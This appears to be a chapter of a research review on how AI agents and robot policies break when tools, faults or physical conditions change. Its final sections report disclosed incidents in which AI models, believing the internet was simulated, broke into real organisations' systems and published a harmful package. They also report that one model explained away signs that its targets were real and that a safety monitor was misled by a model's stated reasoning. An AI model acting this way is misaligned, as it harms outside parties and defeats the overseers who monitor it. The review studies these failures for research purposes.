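Renaming a tool without changing its function is a cleaner test of brittleness, because the best achievable score stays the same. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this test in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* to find out whether agents learn the task or only the interface. They focused on agents trained to imitate a stronger model's recorded runs. In 16 environments, they replaced action names with synonyms or meaningless symbols but kept a full description of what each action did.

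| Agent | Environment | Original names | Two sets of new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM, middle size, trained on recorded runs | Online shop | 61.2 | 4.4, 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5, no such training | Online shop | 46.0 | 56.4, 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, no such training | Online shop | 36.2 | 34.2, 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | Science experiments | 54.6 | 51.2, 50.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | Science experiments | 81.2 | 65.5, 54.5 |

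In one transcript from a shopping task, the action "click" had been renamed "press". The trained agent kept writing "click", although the environment provided a description of the valid actions. The old name was a shortcut that let the agent succeed in training without reading that description.

Training also taught Qwen3-14B something about the task, since the trained model still scored higher than the untrained version after the names changed. GPT-5-mini, which did not have this training, coped with one set of new names in the shop but failed almost completely with the other.

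Gu and colleagues also let agents choose between the old and new names for each action. Their measure, interface reliance, compares the number of times an agent uses the old name (n_old) and the new one (n_new) in each of K tasks:

IR = exp( (1/K) Σ log[ (n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1) ] )

An interface reliance of 1 means no overall preference. On household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, AgentLM's middle-sized model had a value of 15.5, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In the online shop, the same AgentLM model had a value of 1.00, even though renaming had reduced its score there to nearly zero. A preference for familiar names therefore cannot fully explain that drop.

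Agents trained by trial and error can become just as dependent on an interface. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld with 13 tools, then renamed the tools and merged them into five. With one training method and only a one-line description of each tool, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 2.7% of the altered tasks, down from 13.5% before any training.

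With a second training method, success fell much less when the harness supplied detailed descriptions and listed the tools available at each step. It fell 17.3 points, from 86.9% to 69.6%, compared with 47.8 points when descriptions were brief. With brief descriptions, 81.2% of the agent's calls had an invalid format, often because it invented plausible tool names. But each agent had the same kind of information in testing as in training, so part of the benefit may have come from better descriptions of the new tools.

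An obvious remedy is to vary the names during training. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, argue that this is not enough, because an agent can do well on every version it trains on and still rely on a shortcut that fails on another. Their method adds a penalty when an agent treats equivalent tools differently:

penalty = Σ p(a) log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here q(a) is the probability that the agent chooses tool a under a standard interface, and p(a) is the probability that it chooses the tool's counterpart under an altered one. The penalty is zero when the probabilities match. If the agent chooses between two tools with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the standard interface but 0.5 and 0.5 under the altered one, the penalty is about 0.51.

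When agents faced kinds of change they had not trained on, the accuracy of those trained in the ordinary way fell by nearly 25%, and the new method recovered 10.5%. The method also replaces every tool name with a neutral code, such as "function_01", before the model sees it. Some of its resistance to renaming therefore comes from this replacement, which would protect any agent that had learned to use the codes.

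### Faulty tools and changing rules

A tool can also stop working properly while keeping its name. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) disrupted tool calls in customer-service and other tasks with nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, refused logins and outdated data. They also controlled whether the right response was to try again, switch to another tool or give up, since an agent that always retries will look robust if every fault is temporary. Scores fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 points.

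The size of these drops depends heavily on the fault rate. In the standard test, each tool call had up to a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five random faults per task. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved about 22% of a set of retail tasks in that test, compared with 64% when the tools worked. At a 5% fault rate, it solved 53%.

Much of the loss was avoidable. On the same retail tasks, the model's success rate under the standard faults rose from 20.1% to 40.8% when the researchers trained it to recover from faults and gave it a summary of which tools could replace others and how often recovery had worked. The summary alone raised the rate to 36.9%, but the researchers updated it after each test task according to whether the agent had succeeded. An agent in real use may not receive such reliable feedback.

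*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on rules that change without notice. In each of 256 episodes, the agent chooses one of four actions for each case in a series, such as how strongly to respond to a security alert. A hidden rule determines the best action. Partway through, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and the effect of a second factor reverses. The agent can test invented cases at any time to learn the rule. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9.

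Removing the rule change raised the average score by 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, which means GPT-6 Sol's mistakes came more from difficulty learning a rule in the first place than from the change. The weakest models also gained less than a point, because they had learned too little for a change to make much difference. Letting agents keep the evidence from earlier cases raised the average more, by 9.4 points.

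As in the AGNI study, encountering the evidence was not enough for agents to recognize what had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tested more cases per episode than Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaging 113 against 88, but had a lower recognition score, 44.5% against 63.7%. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), by Toh, Majumder and colleagues, reports a similar weakness in agents whose tools have obscured meanings that change during a session. Some agents kept their old beliefs, and others searched exhaustively when they could have worked out the new arrangement from what they already knew.

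Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a grid game with noisy observations, spreading hazards and actions that become less reliable. No model succeeded in more than half of the episodes at any grid size. The main results include no scores for the game without these disturbances, so they do not separate brittleness from the difficulty of the game. The models' ranking changed with grid size, but many of these changes could be due to chance. With 50 episodes per size, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

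### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to create training tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B by trial and error on either 8,000 ordinary tasks or 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 altered tasks. The table shows the model's success rates, in percent, on unseen Endless Terminals tasks.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
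| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| Half altered, from the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| Same, with each action labelled | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 |

Ordinary training mostly improved performance in the unchanged environment. Adding altered tasks to the training more than doubled success after a change, with little or no loss in performance on the original tasks. The gap in success between original and altered tasks does not reflect this improvement on its own. It is about the same for the untrained model as for the model trained on both versions of each task, although the trained model solved four times as many altered tasks.

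The benefit carried over only slightly to TB-Lite, where success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with paired tasks. AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so part of the larger gain on Endless Terminals may come from training on the kinds of change GPT-5.5 tends to produce.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, found that the amount of noise in training affects how well an agent performs. They trained another version of Qwen3-8B with varying amounts of noise, in the form of unclear users and faulty tools, and tested it on food-delivery tasks. With no noise in training, it scored 16.0 in noisy tests and 21.3 in clean ones. When noise was gradually introduced into up to half of the training runs, the scores rose to 21.5 and 22.3. With noise in every run, they were only 13.3 and 14.8. As in the small Atari games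 that Bono and colleagues studied, an agent trained without noise could do better in a noisy test than one trained with it.

In the two studies, ordinary training improved performance in both conditions, but more in the undisturbed one. In the *Bench2Robust* experiments, ordinary training brought almost no improvement under faults, but it did not improve performance with working tools either, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether greater skill carries over to faulty environments.

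In the last row of the AGNI table, the agent must label each action with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Since successful agents tended to diagnose problems first, Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for trying a new fix after a failure and a "diagnose" or "revise" label. The share of failures followed within two actions by one of those labels rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But more of its commands failed, and its success rate on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The agent had learned to use the labels more often without getting better at finding the cause of a failure.

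## Evidence from real machines and deployed services

The agents in earlier sections acted in games, simulators and test computers, where researchers chose the change and could run the old and new versions side by side. Machines in the physical world also face changes that nobody chose, such as a worn gear or a delayed motor command. Moving a policy from a simulator to hardware falls between the two, because the shift is real but engineers still plan the trial and can test several policies on the same machine.

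### The reality gap

The reality gap is the mismatch between a simulator and the physical system it represents. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) lists motors, contacts and delays that behave differently in reality, and simulated images that differ from real camera images. Training can also produce a policy that exploits the simulator's flaws, as with the stamping robot.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure of how far simulated training overestimates what a policy can achieve. An engineer draws n simulators at random from a range of masses, frictions and delays, and picks the policy π that does best in them. The simulation optimisation bias is then

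bias = E[ max over π of Ĵₙ(π) ] − max over π of J(π)

Ĵₙ(π) is the policy's average return over the n simulators, and J(π) is its average over the whole range. The first term is the score that training appears to reach, and the second is the best score any policy can reach. As with the optimizer's curse, the bias is never negative. It shrinks as n grows.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who may be on Mars or on Venus. The person wants to fly as low as possible but can adjust only the spring, and must use one setting for both planets. If Mars comes up too often in a sample of 30 draws, the setting that looks best will suit Mars too well. In their calculation, the height predicted from 30 draws was on average about 0.9 metres lower than any single setting could achieve.

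The chosen policy is seldom the best one, so its performance is usually overestimated by more than the bias. The expected overestimate is the bias plus the policy's shortfall from the best policy. Muratore and colleagues estimate an upper limit on that shortfall by training rival policies on fresh sets of simulators and comparing them with the chosen policy. Their method adds simulators and retrains until the limit is small enough.

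The estimate assumes that the real machine lies within the simulated range. A flaw shared by every simulator in that range adds nothing to the measured bias, even if it badly degrades the policy's performance on the real machine.

### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many variants of a simulated environment instead of one. The simulator draws new physical settings, lighting or camera positions during training, and the policy has to do well on average. This resembles averaging over possible environments in the epistemic POMDP, except that an engineer usually picks the range of variants by hand.

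Muratore and colleagues tested the method on a motorised plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and on a cart that balances a pole. PPO policies trained only on the manufacturer's figures solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with randomisation worked in most cases, so many of the failures were avoidable.

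Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, varied the amount of randomisation used to train networks to fly a racing drone. They measured the drone's physical parameters in flight, then trained networks in simulators that either kept these parameters fixed or varied each by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They trained another, "general" network on ranges wide enough to include a larger drone. Each network flew the real drone around a seven-gate track in three 12-second flights. The table gives average scores from these flights and from simulated flights with the same starting conditions.

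| Variation in training | Simulated score | Real score | Gates passed in each real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 37 |
| General | 70 | 49 | 31 |

The network trained without variation had the highest score in simulation and by far the lowest on the real drone. Another network scored 60 on the same drone, so at least 52 points of the first network's drop from simulation to reality were avoidable.

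Among the networks trained for this drone, the gap between simulated and real scores narrowed steadily from 73 points to 7 as the variation grew. Choosing the network with the smallest gap would mean choosing the 30% network, although the 10% network flew better. Ferede and colleagues appear to have trained one network per setting, so another training run could change the order of the three middle rows, but the difference between 8 and 60 is much less likely to be due to chance.

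The general network flew more slowly, but it could fly both drones. In simulation, the networks trained for the smaller drone crashed the larger one in at least 99.8% of flights, even with 30% variation, while the general network crashed it in 1.2%.

The largest of these hardware studies used more than 10,000 real trials. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation and tested it on a real robot. They varied the lighting, table covering, objects and positions. The average success rate over five tasks was 7% after training in one fixed scene and 38% after training with five randomised factors.

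Randomising only the height of the table raised average success to 27%, and randomising only the camera position raised it to 21%. Changing only the background, the lighting or the extra objects on the table gave average success of between 8% and 15%. These results fit the simulated robot benchmarks, where moving the camera or altering the starting pose hurt performance more than changing the background.

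Jin and colleagues also tested the same policies in altered simulations. With all factors randomised in training, the success rate for pressing a bell was 54% in these simulations and 50% on the robot. For striking a block with a hammer, it was 49% in these simulations but only 11.5% on the robot. A simulated test can therefore predict real performance well on one task and badly on another. The study included no policy trained on real demonstrations, so it does not show how much of the remaining failure another policy could have avoided.

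Optimising a policy in a simulator can improve its performance on a real robot. When Jin and colleagues added trial-and-error training in an unvaried simulator to a version of the model, average real-world success rose from 5.6% to 33.4%. Randomising the simulator during that training raised it to 42.8%. A policy that has only imitated 100 demonstrations per task still has much to learn from practice, and apparently most of what this one learned in simulation also applied to the real robot.

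### Randomising too widely

Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, point out that when environments are sampled from a wide range, some may need opposite solutions, so the agent can unlearn good behaviour. A policy that cannot tell which environment it is in has to compromise between these solutions.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026) measured the effect of such a compromise in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, using a second simulated pendulum as the "real" machine. Its weight was twice what the engineer assumed, and its rod was 1.5 times the assumed length. Policies trained on the wrong values scored −771, where scores closer to zero are better. Training on a very wide range that included the true values hardly helped, with a score of −749. A policy trained on values estimated from ten short measurement runs on the "real" pendulum scored −344.

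Once any measurements were available, varying the values by up to 50% around the estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. Some of that loss may come from too little training, since every policy trained for the same number of steps regardless of how widely the values varied. The test also favours measurement over randomisation, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator was otherwise exact. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful when the simulator leaves something out.

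There is less evidence from hardware about the upper limit. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate. π0.5's success rate on the real robot rose from 30% to 50% when the range of object positions in training grew from 10 to 20 cm, then fell to 40% at 30 cm. Each setting had only ten trials, so the fall represents one fewer success. Training on the wider ranges also used more demonstrations, so the rise may be partly due to the extra data.

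Engineers can use trials on the real machine to set the range over which simulator parameters vary, as in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020). But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that even a self-adjusting range covers only the parameters someone chose to vary. Muratore and colleagues saw a larger gap between simulation and reality on the cart than on the plate for every policy. They suspect a worn plastic gear, which their simulator did not model and which no range of pole lengths or cart masses would have covered.

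Training on randomised simulators can also produce a policy that breaks a safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator can be arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy with the highest simulated reward exceeds the limit on the real system. Training rejects the only safe policy, which takes a different action, because it earns less reward. Since a safety limit is a threshold, a very small mismatch between simulation and reality can be enough to cross it.

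### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire had cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo, which runs hundreds of driverless taxis in the city, had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that was unsure could also request a confirmation check from remote staff.

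According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune described videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. Waymo then paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

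Waymo had introduced the confirmation rules early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but they depended on few cars needing help at once. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At twelve, the backlog grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to answer. The change is much larger for the fleet than for any single car, which meets the same kind of dark signal as in a small outage.

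Waymo itself gave the backlog as the explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks had also failed, and warned that cars could lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's account does not mention the networks. More staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car that cannot reach them. Waymo's main remedy, giving the cars information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively, could help in both cases if the information arrives before contact is lost.

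It is unknown how much of the disruption was avoidable. Human drivers were stuck in the same gridlock, and police had to direct traffic by hand. The confirmation checks may also have prevented collisions, in which case skipping them would have saved time but made the cars less safe. Fortune noted that the number of Waymo cars on the road was unclear, and Waymo's account does not give the number that stalled, so the failure rate cannot be calculated.

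### Models that took the internet for a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its Claude models acted on a wrong belief about their surroundings. In security exercises, the models had to find a secret on a practice computer, and their instructions said they had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models got into real organisations' systems. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth and examined the first three in detail.

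The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public repository, where fifteen outside computers installed it. The model repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite ample evidence that it was real. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real.

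Even a small chance that the target was real should have been enough to stop Mythos 5. When researchers replayed part of the run and asked, the model put that chance at 5%. If an action gains 1 in an exercise and causes harm c on a real system, it is worth taking only if 0.95 is greater than 0.05c, so the harm must be less than 19 times the gain. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less instead of stopping.

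However, the wrong belief does not fully explain the behaviour. In further replays, the researchers added stronger signs that the target was real. At one decision point, the share of responses acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful step about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet kept the model from publishing the package by its original route.

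The other models made different mistakes:

- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete copy. It later realised its error and stopped, but in most replays it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name was nearly identical to the practice target's.
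- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. Another configuration error prevented that, and it eventually broke into an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise.

Whether Opus 4.7 contacted the system depended mainly on whether it believed it had permission. In replays, its rate of contact was 67% when a record showed that the company was a long-established business, compared with 69% without the record. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and most of that contact was only reading.

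In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September, it attributed them to reckless pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. One possible contributor is that many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model could learn from such episodes the shortcut of assuming a simulation whenever it is unsure.

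Training can weaken the bias, just as training on altered software environments helped terminal agents. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had the same early training but then more practice at respecting boundaries, such as giving up when an obstacle is legitimate. Biased reasoning averaged 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The test used 12 simulated scenarios, but it suggests that some of the behaviour was avoidable.

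### What field records leave out

Incidents during deployment have real stakes and can reveal changes that no tester thought of. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

Field records seldom include the comparison needed to measure brittleness. Comparing robotaxis in districts that lost power with those in districts that kept it would show the total effect of the outage, including the part no driver could have avoided. Measuring regret would require a second fleet with different rules in the same blackout. Anthropic could come closer because it had saved transcripts and could replay decisions with one detail changed. But its replays usually covered only a few steps and kept the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue.

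The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly anyone searches. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search began with about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. A company that reports on its own system also controls most of the evidence about what caused an incident.

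Human operators can hide a system's weaknesses or introduce new ones. Remote staff normally settle the cases a robotaxi is unsure about, so a good driving record is partly due to their work. During the blackout, this reliance on remote staff delayed cars. In Anthropic's incidents, people had misconfigured both the internet connection and the command for abandoning a task.

Automated supervision can fail along with the agent it supervises. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

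### Failures in simulation and in the field

Some of these failures resemble those produced deliberately in tests. Like the weaker terminal agents in the AGNI tests, Mythos 5 noticed warning signs but did not draw the right conclusion from them, and it changed its behaviour when told the facts plainly. Unlike Mythos 5, the AGNI agents lost only points on a task.

None of the simulated tests of frozen policies closely resembles the San Francisco blackout. Most of those tests change one thing for one agent at a time. During the blackout, traffic lights failed, traffic built up, and many cars following the same rules needed help from the same staff at once. A simulation of a single car at a dark traffic light could have shown it crossing correctly every time.

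Simulation has another limitation when the failure is mistaking a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic ran a simulated version of the security exercise, with no permitted solution, 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore cannot show how often they would make the same judgement on the real internet, where it would be wrong.
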